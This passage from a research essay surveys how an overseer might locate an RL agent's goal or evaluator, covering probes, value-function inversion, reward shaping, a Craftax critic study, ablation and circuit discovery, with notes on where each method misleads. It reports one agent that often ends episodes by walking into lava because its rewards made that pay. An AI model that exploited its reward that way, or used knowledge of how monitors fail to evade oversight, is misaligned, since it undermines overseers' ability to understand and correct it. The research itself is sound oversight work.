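To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on its activations. A small non-linear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, while linear probes reached 39% at best. (The Craftax study used only linear probes, so it could have missed information encoded non-linearly.) The non-linear probe usually placed the model's own position and the goal near their true locations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the probe's recovered grid. This fits the idea that the model pursues the goal using a faulty map, but the support is limited because several moves can be optimal at once and some mistakes will match a faulty map by chance. Overall, the model's moves matched the best moves on the real grid more often than those on the recovered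 one.

A cell in this task is worth more the closer it is to the goal, G, so the distance to G is the nearest thing to an evaluation in these results. Probes estimated that distance with an average error of about three steps. After the model had finished reasoning, other probes predicted its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. However, the patching experiments did not find where the model might use this information. The researchers copied activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Copying them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. The move always changed when they copied activations at all layers, but this replaces so much of the computation that we learn little about where the choice occurs.

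The study therefore gives evidence of a world model and of short plans, but not of an evaluator. Every prompt set the same kind of goal, so the study doesn't show whether the model would use the same circuits to pursue a different one. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it might compare options partly in that text. In that case, no single pass through the network would contain the whole comparison.

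### Whether goals are internal states

Everything so far assumes that an agent either has an evaluator or doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard question whether goals can be found inside a system at all. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that describing a system as having a goal is a way of predicting it, and that several such descriptions can be equally good. On this view, measuring goal-directedness means measuring how well an observer's model fits a system. They give the example of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves. Nobody could tell whether the mouse was wandering randomly or pursuing the black hole, so whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

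They also argue that different networks can pursue the same goal through very different internal states. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They further argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow.

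Researchers who look for mechanisms can accept much of this and still make the narrower claim that a certain subnetwork's output depends on predicted outcomes, and that changing this output changes which plan the agent chooses. Two people who disagree about what a goal is can test this claim with the same intervention and get the same result.

The experiment with raw weights is weak evidence against this claim, because very different weights can compute the same function, as with the thermostat. The networks also only classified points, so they had no outcomes to compare. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics in suitable settings.

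Their objection is stronger for agents like the Craftax player. If such an agent contains only reflexes, any goal people ascribe to it is a summary of its behaviour, and different summaries may work equally well. The mouse that searches for something yellow is less of a problem. If it has an evaluator, the overseer would find that yellow things score highest, and could predict that the mouse would also run to a lemon. The overseer would have to know what is yellow in the maze to say that the mouse is after cheese.

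## What the highest-valued state reveals about the target

Searching for the highest-scoring state works on Colognese's maze planner because its evaluation function scores outcomes, and the best outcome, with the mouse on the star, scores highest. Evaluators that come with a label, such as critics, are usually value functions. A value function predicts the reward still to come, so it excludes rewards the agent has already collected. The agent may therefore leave the highest-valued state as soon as it can.

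In chess, a won position scores as high as any position can, because a game has a single result, which arrives at the end, and chess programs use that result as the value of the finished game. In tasks where rewards arrive along the way, or where a finished episode has a value of zero, the highest-valued state can be something other than a successful ending.

### Two corridors

Imagine a corridor of five squares, in which an agent can stay where it is or move one square left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for entering square 5, which ends the episode, and nothing for any other move. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent walks straight to square 5, the values are:

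| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Square 4 has a value of 1 because the reward is one move away, and the value is multiplied by 0.9 for each square further back. Square 5 has a value of 0 because nothing follows it. An overseer who searched for the highest value would name square 4 as the target.

That overseer is off by only one square, but always looking one step past the peak would not reliably correct the error. It fails in a corridor with three coins in a row, each worth 1, where the episode ends when the agent takes the last one. The value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at the start, 1.9 after the first coin, 1 after the second and 0 after the third. The peak is therefore at the start, and the state the agent works towards, with every coin collected, has the lowest value.

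The peak also depends on how the training program counts rewards. If the agent earned its reward of 1 for being on square 5 rather than for entering it, square 5 would have a value of 1 and square 4 a value of 0.9. If the episode never ended and the agent earned 1 each time it entered or stayed on square 5, both squares would have a value of 10.

Why does the agent enter square 5 at all, if square 4 has the higher value? A planner that uses a value function correctly also counts the reward it earns on the way:

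score of a move = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward for the move and s′ is the state it leads to. From square 4, entering square 5 scores 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, while staying scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent moves on. A planner that ignored r and went to the state with the highest V would stay at square 4, and square 4 would be its target. The overseer therefore has to find out which quantity the selection rule compares. If it compares r + γV(s′), then V is only part of the evaluation function, and the state with the highest V need not be the target.

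### Working back to the reward

An overseer who has a value function can often recover the reward behind it. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and rearranging it gives:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

E is the average over the states that the action might lead to. *DO-IQS* (2025) presents a method for learning from an expert's decisions about when to stop a process, and uses this formula to get a reward from a learned Q-function. *IQ-Learn* (2021) considers a variant of reinforcement learning that also favours varied behaviour. It proves that, for a fixed policy, the corresponding formula there matches each Q-function with exactly one reward function of this form.

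In the five-square corridor, moving right from square 3 gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and moving right from square 4 gives 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1. The formula correctly puts the reward on the step into square 5. For the coins, it gives 2.71 − 0.9 × 1.9 = 1, then 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1, and finally 1 − 0 = 1, so the overseer recovers all three rewards.

The overseer needs to know the discount factor and the environment's dynamics, meaning which states each action leads to and how often. Suppose they assume a discount factor of 0.8 in the five-square corridor, when the correct value is 0.9. They still recover a reward of 1 for the last move, but they also recover rewards of 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1 for the three moves before it. They would wrongly conclude that the agent is rewarded for making progress.

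Many critics output only V. The overseer can then calculate V(s) − γV(s′) for the steps the agent takes, but this gives only the average reward for the agent's own choices, not the reward for actions it never takes. The subtraction also magnifies errors. If each value is near 10 and may be wrong by 0.5, the difference may be wrong by almost 1, which is the reward for one coin.

A more basic problem is that a critic learns to predict the reward its developers used in training, which they already know. Inverting the critic is useful when it may have learned something different. For example, a critic trained only in mazes with cheese in the top right corner might still predict reward for reaching that corner in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Inverting it in those mazes would reveal this. But the result describes the agent's target only if the agent uses the critic to choose its actions.

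### Shaping can move the peak

Developers often add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, but this practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

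Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and his co-authors proved that potential-based reward shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other addition to the reward may change them unless one assumes more about the environment. Along any path, the potential added on reaching a state cancels with the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the −Φ(s) of the first state remains, and every value V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s). As Klassen notes, this holds for any policy, optimal or not.

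An overseer could therefore find the peak almost anywhere. In the five-square corridor, setting Φ to −2 on square 1 and 0 elsewhere raises the value of square 1 from 0.729 to 2.729, the highest in the corridor. The agent now gets a shaping reward of 2 for leaving square 1, −1.8 each time it comes back, and 0.2 for every step it stays there. If it starts on square 1, its discounted shaping rewards total 2 whether it leaves for good, stays forever, or leaves, returns and leaves again (2 − 1.62 + 1.62). Since the total is the same whatever the agent does, it still walks to square 5.

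Shaping can also remove the peak, because every value becomes zero if Φ equals V. The agent still has a target, since moving left from square 2 now lowers its expected return by about 0.15 and moving right doesn't lower it, but an overseer might take the flat function to mean that the agent is indifferent to everything. Developers have a practical reason to choose a potential close to the true value function, because it makes learning easier. In one grid world that Klassen describes, each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, so a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A critic trained with that potential would have little to predict, and its highest-valued state would mostly reflect the errors in the potential.

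Inverting a shaped critic gives the shaped reward, so the overseer still has to separate out the shaping. One way is to use an action whose reward they already know. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this an anchor action and explains that, without some such fixed point, a reward fitted to behaviour is not unique. In the example above, suppose the overseer knows that staying still should earn nothing. The inverted critic gives 0.2 for staying on square 1, which must all be shaping. It therefore equals −(1 − 0.9)Φ, so Φ is −2 there and the overseer can subtract it.

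Initial Q-values can also cause such differences between critics. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. Under a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. The overseer may therefore need to know the initial Q-values as well as the rewards used in training.

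### An unknown offset

An overseer may recover the value function correctly except for a constant, for example by leaving out the critic's output bias. If every value is too high by b, every recovered reward is too high by b − γb = b(1 − γ).

This does no harm in a task that never ends, because every policy collects the same extra amount. But when the agent can end the episode, a bonus for each step rewards it for carrying on. In the five-square corridor, b = 2 adds 0.2 to every reward. From square 4, entering square 5 now appears to earn 1.2, while staying out forever appears to earn 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. The overseer would predict that the agent never enters square 5. A negative offset causes the opposite mistake, because it makes every step appear to carry a penalty that the agent can avoid by ending the episode.

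The usual remedy is to find a state whose value must be zero. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method that calibrates its values with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward. An overseer can do the same only if the critic has learned a value for such a state. Many training programs set the value after an episode's last step to zero and never train the critic on the finished state, so the critic's output there could be any number.

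### What reward learning can identify

Shaping and offsets raise the question of how much an overseer could learn about a reward with perfect evidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answered this for many kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a known environment. Three of their results bear on value functions:

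| Evidence | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | How the reward for an action is divided among the states it might lead to |
| A policy that chooses better actions more often, in a known way | The same, and any potential-based shaping |
| A policy that takes every optimal action and no others | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal |

The Q-function therefore reveals more than behaviour does, which is a reason to look inside the agent. But it adds only the shaping to what the policy in the middle row reveals, and shaping doesn't affect what the agent ought to do. An overseer who could watch such an agent in every state for as long as they liked would learn as much about its target as they could from the Q-function, though nobody can do this in practice.

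Even a perfect Q-function can leave an agent's target unclear. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The agent might get a reward of 1 for the red room and 0 for the blue one, or the reverse, or 0.5 for either. All three rewards average 0.5, so they produce the same Q-function, and the overseer can't tell which room, if either, the agent prefers. This doesn't matter while the odds stay the same. But if someone locks the blue room, the action always leads to the red one and is worth 1, 0 or 0.5, depending on the reward.

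Skalse and his co-authors proved more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old evidence perfectly can have any average. They note that the result depends on letting the reward vary with the state the agent lands in. If the reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, the Q-function determines it completely.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how bad the problem can get by defining a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank every policy in the same order, and it is at most 1. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1 in a new environment, even if its dynamics differ from the original's in only one state. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in any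 environment where the agent's actions matter. These are worst cases, and a method that prefers simple rewards may do better, but it isn't guaranteed to.

They also showed that an observer who assumes the wrong dynamics when inferring the reward is not guaranteed to find one with the same optimal policies as the true reward. This holds whether the observer works from the optimal Q-function or from behaviour. An overseer who wants to infer the reward from a planner's value function therefore needs to know which dynamics the values reflect. If the planner computed them with its own world model, the overseer needs that model's dynamics, including any errors in them.

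### A critic trained on Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO in a much richer task, Craftax-Classic, to find out whether its critic had learned the game's rules. Craftax-Classic is a fast version of the survival game Crafter, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood, making an iron pickaxe and mining a diamond. The agent earns 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls by a point. Health depends on food, water and energy, and the episode ends when health runs out. Every episode has a new map. The agent sees only the area around it and has no memory of earlier steps.

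The training run lasted 100 billion steps, but the experiments used a copy of the network saved at 10 billion, when improvement had begun to slow. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes with this copy, about 9.4 million steps in all. The agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode but collected a diamond in only 35.0%.

Their method is to change only one feature of a recorded state and see how the critic's prediction changes. In what they call an expected-ordering test, the experimenter creates several altered versions of each state and uses the rules of the game to predict which should have higher values. The success rate is the share of states in which the critic's values match the predicted order. The experimenter edits the observation and reads the output, so the test requires no knowledge of the critic's internal circuits.

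In one episode the researchers plotted, the predicted value started high, fell as the agent completed achievements, and stayed near zero for most of the remaining steps. By step 300 the agent had done almost everything except collect a diamond. The value rose briefly around step 610, when the agent found one. The coin corridor shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, since each achievement gives a reward only once and completing it leaves less reward to come.

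Since the agent has no memory, the critic must estimate progress from the current observation. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it relied on the inventory, the list of materials and tools the agent carries. From each episode they took one observation a fifth of the way through and another four fifths of the way through, and swapped the two inventories. In 89.1% of episodes, both observations had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one. A critic that ordered the values at random would produce this result about a quarter of the time, so the inventory clearly affects the prediction. The researchers swapped all 12 inventory entries at once, so the result doesn't show what each item contributes.

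They then tested whether the critic had learned that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both had the highest value in 95.61% of states. Similar tests gave 87.67% for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and 99.31% for a ripe plant compared with an unripe one. In another test, in 82.25% of states, water raised the predicted value most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

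Naderi and colleagues take the diamond result as strong evidence that the critic has learned the rule. The ordering alone doesn't establish this, because a critic that added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also rank the version with both highest. The inventory results make that explanation less likely, since extra items usually lower the value. The researchers report, for instance, that a state with stone in view usually has a lower value if the agent carries a wood pickaxe, even though it needs one to collect stone. A more direct test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. All the diamond states come from moments when the agent was already facing a diamond, so the result doesn't cover diamonds further away.

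### Why so many episodes ended in lava

The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. The figure was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others. Lava ends the episode immediately with no negative reward, while starving or losing a fight gives a reward of −0.1 for each point of health lost. Because the study discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, regaining a point 50 steps later makes up for only about 60% of the loss. An agent with few achievements left can therefore do better by ending the episode.

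Naderi and colleagues found signs that this explains the lava deaths. Just before the agent entered lava, the critic's prediction was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy was at two units or fewer in 99.2%. The agent still had full health in 57.2% of cases, so it was often not about to die anyway. The predictions can't be exact, though, because if the agent is certain to enter lava on its next move, the state's value should be about 0.

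They then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava, and left the other rewards unchanged. They report that the new agent stopped ending episodes this way and did much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. So the reward for dying matters, but we can't tell from this whether the original agent had learned to seek out lava or just hadn't learned to avoid it, because the penalty would correct either fault. Late in an episode, an accidental death barely reduced the original agent's total reward, so training did little to teach it to avoid one. They trained each agent only once, so the exact rates might differ in another run.

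### What maximising the critic would have suggested

Naderi and colleagues did not search for the critic's highest-valued state, so we can only infer from their results what a search would return. Among the states that occur in the game, those at the beginning of an episode should have the highest values, because the agent's inventory is empty and nearly all the rewards are still available. An overseer who took such a state as the target would conclude that the agent wants to own nothing and will avoid collecting tools, but the agent spends the first few hundred steps collecting them.

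A search over every possible input might do worse. The critic estimates progress from the inventory, so the search could return an input whose features rarely or never occur together, such as a diamond within reach and an inventory that holds only an iron pickaxe. The overseer might then report that the agent wants to reach a diamond without collecting anything else, although it needs to collect wood, stone, coal and iron first.

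Neither search would reveal the lava deaths. Ending the episode is worth 0, far below the values at the start, so it would never appear as the maximum. To predict the deaths, the overseer would have to compare the value of a state late in the episode with 0. If that value is negative, the agent does better by ending the episode, which it can do quickly by entering the lava.

Inverting the critic should reveal the target better than maximising it. An overseer could calculate V(s) − 0.99V(s′) for every step in the recorded episodes and average the results for each kind of event. If the critic is reasonably accurate, a first piece of iron should average about 1 and a second about 0. The changes of 0.1 for health would be harder to detect, because errors in the critic could easily exceed them. Averaging over 9.4 million steps would largely cancel random errors, but not consistent ones, such as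 giving too much weight to the inventory.

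## Locating the evaluator in the network

When an agent has no labelled evaluator, the overseer has to search the whole network for one. The action output is a good place to start, because any evaluator the agent uses must affect it. From there the overseer can work backwards to the components that determine which action is taken, and look for any whose activity depends on how good an outcome is.

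### Tracing back from the action

*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, recommends starting with a pair of inputs that differ very little but lead to different actions. Most of the network's computation is the same for both, so the remaining differences point to whatever decides the action. It also suggests thinking of a network as three parts. The first turns raw input into features such as a ball's position, the second analyses those features, and the third produces the action. An evaluator should be in the second part.

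Suppose the mouse in the hand-built maze planner is at (3,3). It goes right if the star is at (5,3) and left if the star is at (1,3). The overseer can record both runs and use activation patching to copy activations from the run with the star on the left into the run with the star on the right. Copying the star's column makes the mouse go left, but so does copying the scores of all the plans. Patching shows that both affect the choice, but not which one is the evaluation.

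Comparing more mazes can separate them. A mouse at (1,1) is two moves from a star at (2,2), and a mouse at (3,3) is two moves from a star at (5,3). The coordinates differ, but V is −2 in both cases. A component is a better candidate for the evaluator's output if its activity is the same for equally good outcomes and changes steadily as outcomes improve.

A trained network may have no component that scores complete outcomes. It might instead score parts of a plan, for example by judging whether a chess move deals with a threat. The overseer also has to guess what the agent counts as good before checking whether anything in the network tracks it.

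### Supervised probes

Training a supervised probe requires activations from many states and a label for how good each state is, such as the reward the agent later collected or a critic's estimate. The overseer usually trains a separate probe on each layer. A linear probe finds the weighted sum of the layer's activations that best predicts the labels, and its accuracy shows how much information about the labels that layer contains.

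An overseer has to assume something about the target to label the mazes. If the overseer labels them by the mouse's distance from the star, the probe will find V but miss V′, the rival function that favours the top right corner, unless the star is always in that corner. In that case the labels fit both functions, and the overseer will mistake V′ for V.

A critic's estimates can also make poor labels. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that when developers train language models with PPO, the critic's values collapse towards the average reward of a group of responses. A probe trained on such values would learn little about how good any particular state is.

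Even with good labels, the probe may do the evaluating itself. A small non-linear probe can calculate |mx − sx| from the coordinates mx and sx, so it could predict V accurately from a network that stores only positions. The overseer would then report an evaluator that doesn't exist. Linear probes reduce this risk, because no weighted sum of mx and sx equals |mx − sx|, but they miss information that the network encodes non-linearly.

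### Unsupervised probes and the Pong agents

An unsupervised probe needs no labels. Instead, the overseer specifies a property that evaluations must have and trains the probe to find something in the activations with that property. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this on agents that play the two-player game Pong. They describe the work as an initial exploration.

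They trained the agents with PPO and mostly studied one that had separate convolutional networks for its policy and its value function. Their method adapts Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe on pairs of inputs whose answers should be opposite. In Pong one player's gain is the other's loss, so a state's value for one player should be minus its value for the other. The researchers recorded games between two agents and paired the two players' views of each moment. If s and s′ are the two views and f is the probe's output, between −1 and 1, the probe minimises:

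L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first term is zero when the two outputs are opposite. A probe that always returned 0 would also make it zero, so the bracketed term, weighted by α, pushes the outputs towards −1 and 1. For comparison, they trained supervised probes on each layer, with the value network's outputs as labels.

With some versions of the bracketed term, the unsupervised method found value-like directions in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it found directions that tracked which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, and changing α didn't help much. Only the supervised probes found value there. Dumas and colleagues judged the probes by watching their outputs during games and didn't calculate their accuracy, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

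The loss helps explain the failure. The side the ball is on can be encoded as 1 from one player's view and −1 from the other's, which makes L exactly 0. The agent's real value estimates give a higher loss, because the value network mostly predicted an even game until the ball had passed the player. Estimates of 0.1 and −0.1, for example, would give an L of 1.62α. Minimising L would therefore favour a probe that finds the ball's side over one that finds the value.

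The supervised probe may have computed the value itself from the ball's position and direction, so its success doesn't show that the policy network contains an evaluator that only supervision can find. The network may also not need the value of a state, because choosing an action only requires determining which one is better. An overseer might do better to look for differences between the scores of actions.

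In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, a small supervised probe predicts the expected reward from the hidden states of the language model being trained, accurately enough to serve as the critic during training. Like the previous result, this does not show whether the network itself uses the information.

Dumas and colleagues suggest removing obvious features, such as the ball's side, before training the probe, but they did not test this thoroughly. They expect it to be hard in complex games because someone would have to identify all of these features. The method also needs two opposing players. In notes accompanying the study, co-author Robert Klassert proposes a version for single-player games. It compares the agent with noisier copies of itself and requires the probe to give the original the higher value. Other terms in his proposal use the true rewards, which a commenter said felt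 like cheating. The commenter suggested looking at how a feature affects behaviour instead, but noted that this makes it hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected to happen.

### Reading channels and weights

An overseer can also look at the network directly, if it is small or its layout matches the environment. Each channel of a convolutional network is a grid that the overseer can plot beside the maze. Mini and colleagues' 11 cheese-tracking channels are easy to recognise this way, and researchers have found channels in a Sokoban-playing network that store planned moves.

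Evaluations are harder to recognise than locations. A channel that is brightest at the cheese and fades with distance could be a map of values or just a blurred picture of the cheese. If the values are based on route length, putting a wall beside the cheese may help to tell the two apart, because the values should drop sharply on the far side. V does not depend on walls, so a map of V would still look like a blurred picture in this test.

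A unit's weights show what it compares. In the hand-built evaluator, the opposite weights on mx and sx show that h₁ measures how far the mouse is to the right of the star. Weights are much harder to read in trained networks, where a single unit often takes part in several calculations. The size of a weight can also be misleading, since the thermostat's weights could be rescaled without changing what it did.

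### Ablation

Ablation requires very little knowledge of the network. But removing a component can change behaviour for many reasons, so a change doesn't show that the component is part of the evaluator. For example, a maze agent that can no longer see the star will fail to reach it, even if its evaluator is intact.

The replacement value also matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model that answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference. The activations had a typical size of about 2.5 and hardly varied between questions, so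 the model relied on a nearly constant signal that carried no information about the particular city. The effect of zeroing the neurons is therefore not good evidence that they help to answer the question.

An overseer could make the same mistake with an agent. If setting some units to zero makes the agent play badly, the overseer should also try replacing their values with those from other states. An evaluator's output has to differ between outcomes, so swapping in scores from other states should disrupt the agent's choice.

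Ablation can also miss an evaluator. Suppose a planner has two copies of V's network and adds half of each copy's output. Removing either copy halves every score but leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so the mouse behaves as before. An overseer who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Language models have a related kind of redundancy. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe backup attention heads, found by earlier researchers, that stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the main ones.

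### Changing the reward to find the objective

Arun Jose, an alignment researcher, tried to locate an agent's objective by changing it. He trained an agent on one reward for a long time, so that it would know its environment well, and then on a different reward in the same environment. He hoped that the second round of training would therefore mainly change the objective, and that the changes in the weights would show where it was.

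This assumes that the agent works out its actions from its objective and world model each time it acts, which Jose came to think was probably false. If training has also built habits into the policy, training on a new reward changes those too. The new training might also refine parts of the world model that had not mattered before.

He then tried to reverse the change by calculating A − (B − A), where A is the weights after training on the first reward and B is the weights after training on the other one. He briefly retrained the result on the first reward to restore lost skill. He expected the agent to lean towards minimising the other reward, but saw no such tendency.

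This might fail even when the weights that changed are the right ones, as in the thermostat example. Raising the thermostat's target from 20 to 25 degrees adds 5 to one bias and subtracts 5 from the other. Applying the opposite changes to the original thermostat makes it hold the room at 15 degrees, rather than keep the room as far from 25 as possible.

Jose lists several mistakes he made. He assumed without noticing that opposite changes to the weights would produce opposite goals. He also rushed the choice of rewards, which he thought should be as unrelated as possible. Above all, he started experimenting before working out what an objective inside a network would look like. A network might store only a pointer to something in its environment, or it might have many context-dependent heuristics and no single objective.

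He still thought it was worth training copies of the agent on many different rewards and combining the changes, because changes unrelated to the objective might cancel out. But a simple average could also cancel the changes to the objective, since each reward would push it in a different direction. Averaging the sizes of the changes would avoid this, but would also keep changes to any habits that every new reward forces the agent to relearn. The transplanted weights in the Craftax agent are ambiguous for the same reason.

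### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers used to find circuits by hand, patching one component after another. Automated methods treat the network as a graph, in which attention heads and other blocks are nodes and the connections between them are edges, and look for a small set of edges that preserves a chosen behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the main approaches:

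- ACDC removes the edges that have the smallest measured effect on the output when patched.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.
- Mask methods learn which edges to keep by gradually adjusting a number for each one.

The main reason to estimate effects is to save compute. Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge for each example, and the graph that Chen and colleagues use for GPT-2, an early language model, has about 32,500 edges. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, repeats the estimate at several points between two inputs.

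These methods usually need pairs of inputs that differ in whatever the overseer cares about. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls building these pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks. For a maze agent, a pair could be the same maze with the star in two different places. The overseer would measure how strongly the agent prefers one move over another.

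The choice of pairs determines what the method can find. If the overseer only moves the star sideways, h₃ and h₄ in the hand-built evaluator have the same values for both mazes in a pair. Patching them changes nothing, so the method leaves them out. The recovered function is −|mx − sx|, and a search for its maximiser would suggest that the mouse only wants to be in the star's column.

Trained language models show a similar problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task.

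Automated discovery also produces a circuit without identifying which part of it is the evaluator. A maze agent's circuit would include everything that carries the star's position to the action, from the first layers to the last. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that finding circuits is increasingly automatic, while explaining them still largely requires people.

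### Testing the methods where the answer is known

An overseer can trust a method more if it has worked on networks whose evaluators are known. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress at the research organisation FAR AI, Garriga-Alonso (2023) proposed building toy models with known representations of reward and checking whether probes could find them. Researchers would then try the successful probes on more realistic networks and use the results to design better toy models. He suspected that planning networks hold candidate plans together with evaluations of them.

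He said his first toy models had been very easy to understand, but he now considered them unrealistic. He was therefore training a network to play Sokoban, following a 2019 DeepMind paper whose networks solved more levels when they had extra computing time. Sokoban is a more realistic test, but it lacks the main advantage of the toy models because nobody knows beforehand how the trained network represents its goal. He gave no results for the probes in the talk.

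Circuit discovery has a test of this kind, though not for rewards. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". They scored how well each discovery method ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

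For ordinary language models, where nobody knows the right circuit, they measured faithfulness. Let m be how strongly a network prefers the correct answer to an alternative, N the full network, C the circuit, and ∅ the network with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If m is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.75. Their distance score measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so a lower score is better. The table gives results for the known circuit, for IOI in two small models, and for difficult school science questions in the larger Llama-3.1.

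| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Science, Llama-3.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

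Patching each edge measures effects exactly, yet it did worse than random edges on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that it was too slow to run on as many examples, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. The best-scoring method, at 0.81, would still rank an edge from outside the circuit above one from inside it about a fifth of the time.

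The benchmark's organisers later invited other researchers to improve on these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples. The entry that discarded these edges matched or beat the earlier methods on several tasks, but did worse than EAP on one set of multiple-choice questions, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

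All the tasks in this benchmark are sentence completions, sums or multiple-choice questions for language models. None requires an agent to compare plans, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a method could find an evaluator.

### Why the evaluator may not be in one place

Even a good method will struggle to locate the evaluator if the network spreads its evaluation over several units. The hand-built evaluator already spreads V over four, and each matters only in some mazes. With the mouse at (1,1) and the star at (2,3), removing h₁ doesn't stop the mouse from reaching the star, because h₁ only penalises squares to the right of the star. An overseer who tested only mazes like this would not count h₁ as part of the evaluator. A large network might spread its evaluation over thousands of units.

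The network may also calculate evaluations more than once. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a transformer that evaluates outcomes at several stages needs a separate evaluator for each. A recurrent network can reuse one evaluator because it applies the same weights repeatedly. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching a single layer never changed the next move, but patching all the layers always did. Repeated evaluation would fit these results, as would other kinds of redundancy.

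Components can have several functions too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but varied much more between extractions for the same task. An overseer therefore has to choose between a stable circuit that includes a lot unrelated to the task and a more specific one that may change when it is extracted again.

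### Several circuits for one behaviour

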